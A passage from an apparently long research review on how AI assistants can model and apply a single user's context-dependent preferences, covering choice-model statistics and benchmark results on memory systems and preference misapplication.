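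|---|---|---|
| Example user: leads of 4 points in opposite directions, three quarters of sessions from work | 0.2% | 9% |
| Mild preferences: leads of 1 point in opposite directions, equally common | 23% | 27% |

For the example user, 50 sessions would probably be enough to tell the two models apart. A user with the normal distribution would have less than a 1% chance of having no even splits in those sessions, while the two-profile user would have a 91% chance. For the user with mild preferences, a conventional test on even splits would need about a thousand sessions. A researcher can therefore tell discrete from continuous variation when a person's preferences reverse sharply, but hardly ever when they shift a little.

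### From many people to one

Identification results usually assume many people, each with one fixed set of preferences. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, examines reward factorization, which gives each user their own weights on shared features. In earlier tests, reward models that ignored the user often matched or beat personalized ones. Kang asks when a system can learn the shared features well enough to give each user the best answer.

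The condition is that users differ enough. Their weights must cover every direction in the space of features that could change which answer is best. A simple way to guarantee this is for the matrix

G = average over users of λ(u) λ(u)ᵀ

to have full rank, where λ(u) is the list of user u's weights. If the condition holds, a system that always acts on its current best estimate loses only a limited total amount of reward, however long it runs. If it fails, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learning method in a broad class. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, the total loss had leveled off within 200,000 rounds.

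One person cannot meet this condition alone. A user with a single profile supplies one list of weights, which gives G a rank of one. The example user's two profiles raise the rank to two, far short of ten. An assistant therefore has to learn the features from many people and use the individual's choices only to estimate that person's weights. Kang's proof also assumes that the system knows which user made each choice. For a person with several profiles, the system would similarly need to know which profile was active for each choice, which an ordinary log does not record.

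Estimates of one user's preferences are also imprecise when each context contains few choices. Even 200,000 rounds split among ten users amount to only 20,000 comparisons each, and PRISM participants held about six conversations each. If a user picks terse answers 74% of the time in some context, an estimate of that rate from ten comparisons has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. One person's sessions are also not independent draws from a population, since the user may learn, tire or change over the months it takes to collect them. Recruiting another thousand people improves estimates for the population but does not show how many profiles this user has.

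In *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2011) tested how well estimation works with realistic amounts of data. They simulated 31 forms of variation in preferences and estimated mixed logits more than 16,000 times. Every method captured differences between people, provided the sample was large enough. When preferences also varied from one choice to the next, the methods were much less reliable at separating the two kinds of variation. Only the most computationally demanding method captured both adequately, and it was very slow. They also found that mixed logits may need more data than researchers commonly assume, especially when each person makes only one choice.

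The models in these simulations had no record of the context. Reliable labels for work and study sessions would make the example user's two profiles easy to estimate, but a researcher would still need choices from situations that fall between the two to learn what the user prefers in them.

### Classes that are not profiles

A latent-class model will usually find classes, whether or not people come in distinct types. Suppose that a user's preference for terse answers is usually mild but sometimes very strong, with every degree in between. A two-class model may fit one class to the mild cases and the other to the strong ones, and an analyst may then name them "relaxed" and "hurried". Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran demonstrated this problem in 2003 using models of how people change over time. They simulated data from one group whose values were not normally distributed, and standard measures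 of fit favored two or more groups. Their models described growth rather than choices, but the same problem can arise in choice models because a mixture of a few simple distributions can imitate one skewed distribution.

With enough classes, a latent-class model can approximate almost any distribution of preferences. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) compares mixed logits with models of travel choice that have 2,048 classes. These classes are points on a grid that approximates a distribution of unknown shape, not 2,048 kinds of traveler. A two-class model may likewise be a coarser approximation of such a distribution.

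Researchers often choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(N),

where N is the sample size and lower values are better. As Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, explain, researchers cannot simply remove classes one at a time and apply the usual test to the change in likelihood. The BIC avoids that problem, but it selects the best approximation for the amount of data available. If preferences are really continuous, more data will usually justify more classes, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to N while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. A count that stays at two as the record grows is better evidence for two profiles than a count of two in one small sample.

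Differences in noise can also look like differences in preference. If the user chooses more erratically in the evening, a two-class model may fit a strong preference for terse answers in one class and a weaker one in the other, even though the user's preference hasn't changed. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, examine how differences in scale create correlations between preference weights by making all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. When one class's scores are a constant multiple of the other's, noise is the simpler explanation. But noise cannot explain a reversal like the example user's.

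People may also differ in how they decide. Someone who always takes the shortest answer, whatever else it contains, is following a rule rather than weighing length against quality. A logit can reproduce this only with an enormous weight on length. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, looked for such rules among 1,676 Danish drivers, who each made eight choices between a cheaper and a faster commute. About 14% always chose the cheaper trip and 6% always chose the faster one. The researchers fitted models with and without separate classes for people who considered only cost or only time:

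| Model | Log-likelihood | Standard deviation of the value of time (kroner per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −8,926 | 0 |
| Logit with rule classes | −8,030 | 0 |
| Mixed logit | −7,361 | 268 |
| Mixed logit with rule classes | −7,350 | 126 |

In the last model, the two rules accounted for fewer than 10% of drivers, yet including them cut the estimated spread in the value of time by more than half. The figure of 126 describes only the drivers who trade time against money. The log-likelihood improved by only 10 points, so two models with nearly the same fit gave very different estimates of how much preferences vary. The choices do not prove that anyone used a rule, because a driver who always picks the cheaper trip may never have seen a time saving worth the extra money. To test whether an assistant's user follows a rule of always picking the shorter answer, someone would have to offer a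 slightly longer answer that was much better in other ways.

### Comparisons of fit

Greene and Hensher made an early direct comparison of the two main choice models, mixed logit and latent class. They asked 274 drivers in New Zealand to make 16 choices each between a two-lane road, a four-lane road and a four-lane road with a grass median, which differed in travel time, cost and other features. They tried two to five latent classes and chose three. The log-likelihood was −4,095 for an ordinary logit, −3,595 for the mixed logit and −3,533 for the latent-class model.

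The latent-class model's lead of 62 points in log-likelihood is less decisive than it looks. Its classes could differ in every weight, while the mixed logit let only the weights on travel time vary. Based on the parameters listed in the study, the latent-class model has 16 more parameters. The BIC penalty for them is equivalent to 67 points of log-likelihood if N is the number of choices, which favors the mixed logit, but only 45 if N is the number of drivers, which favors the latent-class model. Neither count is obviously correct, because choices by the same driver are not independent.

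The two models also gave different forecasts for a 50 percent rise in travel time on the two-lane road. The mixed logit predicted that the road's share of choices would fall by 9.3 percentage points, and the latent-class model predicted a fall of 3.0 points. Greene and Hensher did not test the models on held-out choices and concluded that neither was clearly better overall.

No model was best overall in later comparisons either. In 2002 Rick Andrews, Andrew Ainslie and Imran Currim simulated households' purchases and tested models on choices they had held out. Discrete and continuous models predicted these choices about equally well, except when each household had made few purchases. The continuous models then predicted very poorly, although they still fitted the original data better. Assistants could have the same problem, because their records of any one context are often short. In 2013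 Michael Keane and Nada Wasi compared six models on ten datasets, and none was best on all of them. More flexible models, including one that combined discrete types with normal variation inside each type, usually outperformed both the latent-class model and the standard mixed logit.

*A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* (Hancock and Buckell, 2025) drops the latent-class assumption that preferences about different attributes change together. In a discrete mixture, each preference has its own set of possible values, and the share of any combination is the product of the separate shares. If a user wants long answers in 25% of sessions and a gentle tone in 40%, the model predicts that they want both in 10%.

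When preferences for different attributes are independent, a discrete mixture can model them with far fewer parameters than a latent-class model. With four attributes that each have two possible weights, a discrete mixture needs eight weights and four probabilities, while a latent-class model with all 16 combinations would need 64 weights and 15 probabilities. Hancock and Buckell's generalized version adds parameters that allow some combinations to be more common than independence would imply. They report that it substantially outperformed latent classes in data on smoking preferences. Because it includes both simpler models as special cases, it must fit the data used for estimation at least as well as either of them, but it may not predict new choices better.

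### Why better fit may not improve prediction

A model can fit a person's choices much better without better predicting the first choice of a new session. Suppose the example user makes two terse–long comparisons in each session. For the first, a model with one noisy profile assigns a terse choice a probability of 74%, and so does a two-profile model that isn't given the context. Yet the two-profile model gains 0.42 points of log-likelihood per session, or 42 over 100 sessions, because it accounts for the fact that the two choices in a session usually match. The gain comes entirely from predicting the second choice. Once the user has picked a long answer, the two-profile model raises the probability of another from 26% to 93%.

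Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, show that the gain of any mixture model over a model without mixing divides exactly into two parts:

gain in fit = choice consistency + gain on single choices.

Choice consistency measures how much better the model explains a person's choices together than one at a time. It is useful only when a forecast can draw on that person's other choices. The model's gain on single choices also helps when those other choices are unknown.

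They measured both parts in two datasets. In the first, 373 people recorded 11,022 trips by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot, with a median of 27 trips each. In the second, 2,147 people in the UK made six choices each about Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers divided the people into five groups and held out each group in turn. The mixture models had these average gains over a model without mixing, in points of log-likelihood on the data used for estimation:

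| Data and model | Gain in fit | Choice consistency | Gain on single choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, mixed logit | 986 | 1,114 | −128 |
| Trips, latent classes | 684 | 717 | −32 |
| Vaccines, mixed nested logit | 1,475 | 1,375 | 100 |
| Vaccines, latent classes | 1,280 | 1,225 | 55 |

Consistency accounted for more than 90% of the gain in every mixture tested. In the travel data it accounted for more than 100%, so the mixtures predicted single trips worse than the simple logit did. The mixed logit also did worse for people whose data were not used to fit the models, giving the chosen mode an average probability of 73.9%, compared with 77.8% for the simple logit.

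The losses on single trips arise because these mixtures assume that each person has one stable set of preferences. Travelers also repeat themselves for other reasons, such as having to bring the car home after driving to work. The model can account for this extra repetition only by overstating how much people's preferences differ, which distorts its forecasts of single trips. Overfitting is not the main reason, since the gap between fit and prediction would exist even if the model were correct and its parameters exactly right. The problem grows with the length of the record. When the researchers shortened the travel records, the mixed logit was better than the simple logit on single choices when there were few choices per person, but became worse at between ten and fifteen.

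Assistants' logs contain similar repetition. When a user asks for a shorter answer and then sends three follow-up questions, the four messages are not independent evidence of the user's preferences. A model that treats them as independent may overestimate how far apart the user's profiles are.

Hess and van Cranenburgh's *Flexibility without foresight* (2025), an earlier version of the work, concluded that mixture models improve forecasts only for people whose choices were used to estimate the model. The later version concludes that they can also improve forecasts for anyone else whose earlier choices are available. With those choices, the mixtures overtook the simple models, and their advantage grew with every additional choice. This matters for assistants because an assistant with a memory usually has the user's earlier choices.

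But a person's past choices help predict the next one only if the same preferences still apply. Suppose a model assigns each person permanently to either the work profile or the study profile. After the example user picks terse over long ten times at work, the model would give a 98% probability to a terse choice in that evening's study session. The true probability is 2%, so the simple forecast of 74% would be more accurate.

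Adding random variation within each person does not solve this. *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models* (2021) tested whether models with both between-person and within-person variation could predict individuals' choices accurately enough for recommender systems. According to Hess and van Cranenburgh's summary, adding within-person variation did not improve predictions over a standard mixed logit, and mixed logits predicted little better than an ordinary logit when forecasts did not use the person's earlier choices. Becker and colleagues' simulations also showed little benefit from modeling within-person variation unless it was very large. In both cases, the models allowed preferences to vary but did not use context to predict how.

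### A study that could decide the matter for one user

To defend profiles, a researcher needs an experiment that repeats comparisons within alternating sessions. The same experiment can also test continuous weights if the researcher records the context each time and holds out some sessions and contexts. It might start by comparing choices made ten minutes before a meeting with choices made on an evening with no deadline. Where possible, the researcher should assign the time limit at random, so that it does not always coincide with the same hour or subject.

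In each session, the user would ask a real question and choose from a terse, a medium and a long draft. Later in the session, after other tasks, the user would choose between a terse and a long draft for each of two more questions. The drafts should differ in length but not accuracy, and the lengths should be the same in both contexts. Thirty sessions in each context would provide 180 choices.

The researcher would compare three models: one noisy profile, two profiles with a router, and weights that vary continuously with the time available. She would fit each model to 20 sessions from each context and test it on the other ten. She should score the first choice in each held-out session separately, because it tests whether the model can predict from the context alone. Later choices test whether the model can also learn from what the user has just done. If one noisy profile predicts the first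 choices as well as the other models do, the extra profiles or weights are not worth estimating.

These sessions could show that context matters, but they would not separate two profiles from continuous weights, since both models can match the user's choices in the two familiar contexts. For that, the study needs about 20 sessions in a context between them, such as an hour before a meeting, and the researcher must leave all of these out of the fitting. If the example user's preferences there are halfway between the two profiles, the models make very different predictions:

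| In the held-out context | Two profiles | Continuous weights |
|---|---|---|
| User picks the medium draft from three | 18% | 45% |
| Two terse–long choices in a session agree | 96% | 50% |

The two-profile predictions are the same whatever weights the router uses, so the researcher does not need to know how likely each profile is to be active an hour before a meeting. Over 20 sessions, a user with two profiles would have about a 5% chance of picking the medium draft at least seven times, while a user halfway between those profiles would have an 87% chance.

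A frequent choice of medium drafts could still come from a third profile that applies only before meetings. Testing this requires observing the user's choices in more contexts, perhaps half an hour and two hours before a meeting. With a third profile, the choices would stay much the same over a range of times and then change abruptly, whereas with continuous weights they would shift a little at each step. If the abrupt change came at a slightly different time each day, distinguishing it from a gradual shift would take many more sessions.

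If the two profiles are equally likely an hour before a meeting, the medium answer is best for the example user under either model, so the result would mainly affect whether the assistant should ask before answering.

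## Whether assistants apply a preference in the right context

An assistant may have perfectly accurate profiles of a user and still apply the wrong one. Designers can ignore this problem only if they treat variation in the user's preferences as noise. A system with profiles or continuous weights has to identify the context of each request, and an assistant that asks the user for clarification has to detect when the context is unclear. Most assistants built on language models have no separate component that identifies the context and selects which preferences to apply. The model generates an answer directly from some stored memories and the current conversation.

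If three quarters of the example user's requests come from work, always giving the terse answer earns an average of 3 points per request. Switching between terse and long answers earns 4 points when the assistant recognizes the context correctly and nothing when it doesn't. If the assistant recognizes both contexts equally well, it must therefore be right more than 75% of the time for switching to be better.

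### Finding the relevant part of a user's history

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether models could learn from past conversations which preference belongs to which context. In each of 756 test cases, the model received eight earlier conversations with a simulated user and one new request. The user's preferences depended on a person, place, tool or other element of the situation. In one example, a researcher wants to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen but on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The simulated users expressed such preferences indirectly, by criticizing the assistant's drafts until one satisfied them.

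The model then had to describe the preference behind the new request. Kim and colleagues split both the true preference and the model's description into individual requirements. Precision is the share of requirements in the model's description that were correct, and recall is the share of true requirements that the description covered. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall.

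Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their errors are more informative than their scores. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only the earlier conversations that shared the new request's context, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. The researchers also read 50 of the worst descriptions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that 86% of them included a preference from the wrong context.

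Kim and colleagues were surprised that most models did best when the user's preference had changed over time. This was probably because the models relied on the latest conversations, which in those cases contained the current preference. Relying on them works for lasting change but not for a user who moves back and forth between contexts. When the example user starts work in the morning, the latest conversation may be last night's study session.

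The test was also easier than many real situations because every request named the person or thing the preference depended on. The example user words the request the same way at work and when studying, so an assistant would need other clues, such as the time of day or the open project.

### How memory systems lose the context

Assistants seldom reread all of a user's old conversations. A memory system extracts or summarizes information from them, and the model receives only what the system returns. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this process preserves the context. Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases in which a simulated user's memories conflict and the request doesn't resolve the conflict. In 193 cases, the right answer depends on an unstated context. In another 121, the user's behavior keeps going back and forth, and in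 227 the sources disagree, as when a written policy contradicts a verbal exception.

The researchers turned these memories into long series of conversations and ran four memory systems on them. To preserve a context conflict, a system must keep both preferences and the condition attached to each. Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If a system keeps "wants terse answers" but loses "at work", or drops the study preference altogether, the assistant sees one settled preference and has no reason to ask the user about it.

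Li and colleagues used MemPABench to study how memory affects an agent's behavior. In this benchmark, preferences differ between work and personal life for 18 of 56 user–attribute pairs. Each user's history covers 99 sessions over four simulated months, and the agent has to learn the preferences from the user's reactions. It must then choose a setting for every attribute in both contexts, without access to the original conversations.

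The researchers combined four language models with four kinds of memory. Three of these search for stored text that resembles the user's current message. The fourth, file memory, keeps a running summary that the agent reads in full. The table also shows how the agents did with no memory and when the researchers told them the correct setting:

| Memory | Correct settings | Both contexts correct, where they differ | Correct before and after a lasting change |
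|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Retrieval barely improved on random choices, which would have been correct 45.2% of the time. A search based on the current message tends to find earlier tasks on the same subject, not the user's complaints about how the agent handled them. In a sample of the agents' inputs, an applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval and in 60 of 111 with file memory. For example, one user objected to a reminder the agent sent without being asked. Simple retrieval later found the reminder but not the objection, and the agent again chose to contact the user often.

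File memory helped agents learn preferences and keep up with lasting changes, but it did not help them separate the two contexts. In 26.9% of the pairs, the agent also used one context's correct setting in the other. For example, a user asked the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and with three of the four language models the agent also followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

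If file memory's 59.2% accuracy applied to these pairs, and errors in the two contexts were independent, both settings would be correct about 35% of the time. Both were correct only 14.4% of the time, which suggests that the agents often learned one setting and used it in both contexts. With only 18 pairs, the drop from 21.8% without memory could be chance, but file memory clearly did not solve the problem of getting both settings right.

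Preferences need to be stored and retrieved together with their contexts. Project-scoped memory enforces this by tying each memory to a project. Conditioning on a continuous variable, such as available time, requires more detail. A memory labeled "when studying" is enough to select a profile, but it doesn't record whether the user had ten minutes or a whole evening.

### Using a preference where it does not apply

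Models also misapply preferences when they have both the right memory and a description of the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user asks what to order at a market hall counter, and their stored preference is to drink coffee only if it is hand-poured and single-origin. Their prepaid wristband has enough credit for any drink in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

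Eight models took two versions of the test. In one, they chose among four ready-made replies, and in the other they wrote their own. These are the percentages of pairs:

| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
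| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Most of the models could often tell the two situations apart, but they did not act on the difference when they wrote their own answers. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply in both situations for 719 pairs, but when it wrote its own answers for those pairs, it used the preference in both situations 89% of the time. In the coffee example, it chose the house drip coffee from the list when credit was short, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another coffee shop later.

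That example also shows that the labels are disputable, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might rather have none than drink from the urn. Lu and colleagues had two annotators check 200 pairs, after rewording situations in 107 of them. Both annotators agreed with the intended labels in 90% of the pairs, including all 93 with unchanged wording. But a language model judged the written answers, and no human checked its verdicts. The verdicts do depend at least partly on the stored memories. In situations where the preference applied, the answers' average score for relying on it was 78 to 88 out of 100 with the memories and 11 to 16 without them.

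The researchers excluded a pair if either answer hedged, for example by recommending one option if the user is alone and another if they have company. Advocates of conditional answers would recommend them when the context is unknown, but in PairPref the user has just described the situation, so a conditional answer avoids the decision the test is meant to measure. The results are therefore not evidence against conditional answers in general. Scores would have been low even without this exclusion. The researchers removed 6 to 18% of each model's pairs for hedging or invalid outputs, and if all of those had counted as successes, the best model would still have succeeded in only about 29% of pairs.

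A stricter prompt stating that a true preference may not apply to the situation helped only some models. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, and got both answers right in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. The other four models that wrote answers under this prompt still used the preference in both situations in 72.5 to 85.5% of pairs. When choosing among ready-made replies under the stricter prompt, all eight models misused preferences less often, but seven also used preferences less often when those preferences applied.

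Instructions worked much better where social convention makes the right choice obvious. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models the memories of ten invented users, each with five preferences about style, such as jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as a letter to a tax agent about a discrepancy. These are the results for four of the models, with and without an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task:

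| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with the instruction | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

All ten models could list the stored preferences without error, so memory was not the obstacle. Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem by itself, since it increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared. In the one family where they combined reasoning with the instruction, the reasoning version became more selective than the non-reasoning version.

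BenchPreS contains only clear cases, because the researchers kept a label only if all three annotators agreed. Nearly everyone knows that a letter to a tax agent should not be full of jokes. But no convention requires long explanations for studying, and many students prefer short ones. Telling an assistant to use preferences "where appropriate" would not help it with the example user unless the assistant had also learned what this person wants in each context.

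The PairPref results can be compared with the 75% threshold from the example. With ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 used a preference in 76.4% of the situations where it applied and 11.5% of those where it did not. An assistant that applied the terse preference at these rates and gave long answers otherwise would earn about 3.2 points per request, slightly more than the 3 points for always being terse. At GPT-6 Astra's rates for written answers, about 78% and 67%, it would earn only 2.7. Someone who favors a single profile could therefore argue that assistants that write their own answers do not yet recognize context well enough to make switching worthwhile.

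Deciding whether a preference applies before writing the answer might change that. Lu and colleagues also had a model judge whether the preference applied, without writing an answer. It classified the preference as applicable in 87.9% of the situations where it applied and in 25.2% of those where it did not. Those rates would give the example user about 3.4 points. Both discrete profiles and continuous weights could use this step as an explicit router. It would help only if the model followed the decision when writing, which Lu and colleagues propose to test.

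### Noticing that the context is missing

TANGLE tests what an assistant does when the conversation does not reveal the context. In one case, a user asks for the fastest way to reach Greg about a work update. Greg's memories support talking in person in one work setting and sending a detailed text in another, but the user does not mention which setting Greg is in now.

Yang and colleagues gave five models the complete memories, so that none could be lost by a memory system. Two other language models scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether it recognized the conflict, whether its confidence matched the evidence, and whether it asked for the missing information. Every model scored lowest on asking. In a balanced sample of 60 cases, one judge gave an average of 3.36 for recognizing the conflict but only 1.74 for asking. When the researchers added six related but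 irrelevant memories, these scores fell to 3.27 and 1.54. Dey and colleagues likewise found that models represented uncertainty internally but seldom used it to choose a response.

Models scored highest on context conflicts, with an average total of about 15 points out of 20, compared with about 12 for disagreeing sources and 10 to 11 for behavior that went back and forth. They may be better at recognizing that a preference depends on the setting than at judging whether someone's latest habit will last.

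Simple rules do not replace this judgment. A majority vote among the memories tied in 28.0% of the context conflicts, and in 71.5% the margin was at most one memory. Breaking the ties would not fix the rule, because most of the example user's memories would come from work and the majority would always favor terse answers. A program that looked for opposing words in the memories found only 18% of the conflicts.

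Yang and colleagues therefore designed the Conflict-Aware Action Policy (CAAP), which separates the decision from the writing. The model first notes what is uncertain and what information is missing. It then chooses one of six actions:

- commit to an answer
- give a conditional answer
- ask the user
- verify the information
- defer the decision
- suggest a trial that the user can reverse

The instructions tell the model to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. In a second step, the same model writes a response that carries out that action. If the example user mentioned an exam, the model could commit to a long explanation. Without such a clue, it might put a short answer above a longer one, or ask the user. The model considers the same probabilities and losses as the value-of-information calculation, but weighs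 them by judgment instead of computing them.

CAAP did not tell the models which kind of conflict they faced, but they still tended to choose sensibly, using conditional answers or questions for context conflicts, reversible trials for fluctuating behavior, and verification for disagreeing sources. CAAP had a mixed effect on quality. All three models tested matched their confidence to the evidence better with it. GPT-4o also asked better questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the information that mattered for the decision, so Gemini's overall score barely changed.

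The scoring may also favor caution too much, because it rewards good questions but has no penalty for taking up the user's time. Every case contains a conflict that the available evidence cannot resolve, so the benchmark cannot measure how often CAAP would ask when the context is already clear. A fairer test would mix TANGLE's cases with ones like PairPref's, where the user has already described the situation and does not need to be asked.

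### What real users preferred

The benchmarks above count an answer as right if it follows a rule that researchers or language models wrote. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked the people concerned. Its 87 participants compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their stored memories. The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
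|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Stronger personalization was thus less popular, and even the most careful version had only a small lead. The results varied with the model that wrote the answers. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the answer with memories more often than the one without for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred it about half as often as the one without. The researchers chose questions where memories made a large difference to the answer, so the percentages do not describe everyday use.

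Automatic judges favored answers with memories much more often than the participants did. Among pairs with a clear preference, participants chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while a language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time and a standard reward model 81%. Training an assistant to score well with such judges would encourage the overuse that PairPref found.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a small logistic model on participants' choices between answers with and without memories, using features such as length, headings and the relevance of the memories. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people outside its training data, compared with 55.0% for always guessing that people preferred the answer without memories. More relevant memories made the personalized answer more likely to be preferred, while assumptions that went beyond the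 question made it less likely. The model used the same weights for everyone, so it estimates when people in general welcome personalization, not which profile one person wants now. The study also did not record participants' situations, so it cannot distinguish a preference used in the wrong context from one that the memory system had got wrong.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on simulated users based on real people's behaviour. The researchers used a language model to turn more than a million records of what people viewed, liked or skipped on social media over 30 days into 200 detailed users with messages, calendars and chatbot histories. The best of the eight systems scored 53.7% overall. After a user had moved to another city without announcing it, the systems gave suitable local recommendations in 47 to 70%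 of cases, although the location data showed the move.

The effect of memory on unwanted personalization depended on the model. On three tests of whether a system could refrain from using personal information, replacing the full history with a written summary lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57% to 70%. GPT-5.5 also relied on preferences after the need behind them had passed, in 51% of cases when it retrieved facts through Mem0 and 26% when it used a written summary.

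Jiang and colleagues also followed 1,554 interests over time and found that 77% kept recurring, 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and 1% were brief bursts. These figures don't establish how stable real people's preferences are, because the underlying dataset protects privacy by pooling about ten people with similar interests and drawing each simulated user's records from the pool. A simulated user who seems to switch interests may therefore be a mixture of several people who never did. The data cannot separate within-person from between-person variation, and 30 days is a short time to look for lasting change.

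The fully simulated users in CUPID, TANGLE and MemPABench have context-dependent preferences by design. These benchmarks can show that an assistant fails to follow a profile, but they provide no evidence that real people have profiles and cannot show how often real people's contexts conflict. In TANGLE, for example, the researchers built every case to contain a conflict.

Simulated users are also more consistent than people, and they do not get tired of questions. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so an assistant that learned from them would face much more error than MemPABench includes. Real users may be easier to learn from in other ways, because they leave clues such as the time, the device and the open document, and they can correct a wrong answer at once. The failure rates in these benchmarks are therefore poor predictors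 of failure rates in daily use. Comparisons between systems on the same cases, such as file memory against retrieval or choosing a reply against writing one, are more trustworthy.

The benchmarks also barely test continuous variation. MemPABench has two contexts, work and personal life, and each pair in PairPref has two situations, one where the preference applies and one where it does not. An assistant with a good two-profile router could score very well on both and still give the wrong answer to a user with an hour to study before a meeting. To test continuous weights, a benchmark would have to vary something like the time available in small steps and check whether the assistant's answers change with it.

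## Which preference to serve when a person's profiles conflict

Suppose someone often asks an assistant for distraction late at night and wishes the next morning that it had refused. Even perfect predictions of both reactions would not determine whether the assistant should grant the request.

The user with work and study profiles doesn't pose this problem. Each of those profiles covers different answers, and in the evening the user has no complaint about the terse answers they got at work. Here both profiles judge the same answer, so identifying the context correctly doesn't settle which one should count. They might score four responses to the same request like this:

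| Profile | An hour of stories | One short, funny story | One gruesome story | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Morning | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on the night profile. The hour of stories has the highest average score if w is above 0.625, refusal does if w is below 0.375, and the short, funny story does in between. For the work and study profiles, w was the probability that a profile applied, which an assistant can estimate. Here w is how much each profile's scores should count, which an assistant can't learn from any record of the person's choices.

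### Serving the choice made in the context

One answer is to set w to 1 at night and tell the stories. The user is an adult who is awake at 1 a.m., perhaps lonely or anxious, and by the time they object at breakfast they no longer feel that way. Refusing would also mean the assistant decides when the user should sleep.

The objection is that people sometimes approve of things in the moment that go against their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users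 later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The ratings do not prove that users were mistaken, because people may simply want to defer to an assistant, as Sharma and colleagues note.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people's social media use for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 sessions. People regretted night sessions more than day sessions of the same length, although the interval around the estimate almost reached zero and "night" lasted until 10 a.m. Regret correlated more strongly with staying longer than intended (0.48) than with session length (0.20). These findings suggest that the person in the example may object to the hour more than to the stories.

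### Serving only what holds across contexts

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy benefits people whose choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that never overrules a choice. Option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person can face every menu in every condition, and chooses consistently within each condition, the rule requires unanimity, so x is better than y only if every profile scores x higher.

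This approach needs no value of w, because it accepts a ranking only if it holds for every w from 0 to 1. It also doesn't require points at night to be worth as much as points in the morning. In the example, it rules out the gruesome story, which both profiles rank below the funny one. It can't rank the other three responses, so the designer's default would decide among them. Taken literally, it would rank even fewer responses, because one mistaken choice in a thousand is enough to violate "never", so a developer would have to apply it to estimated profiles instead of the raw log.

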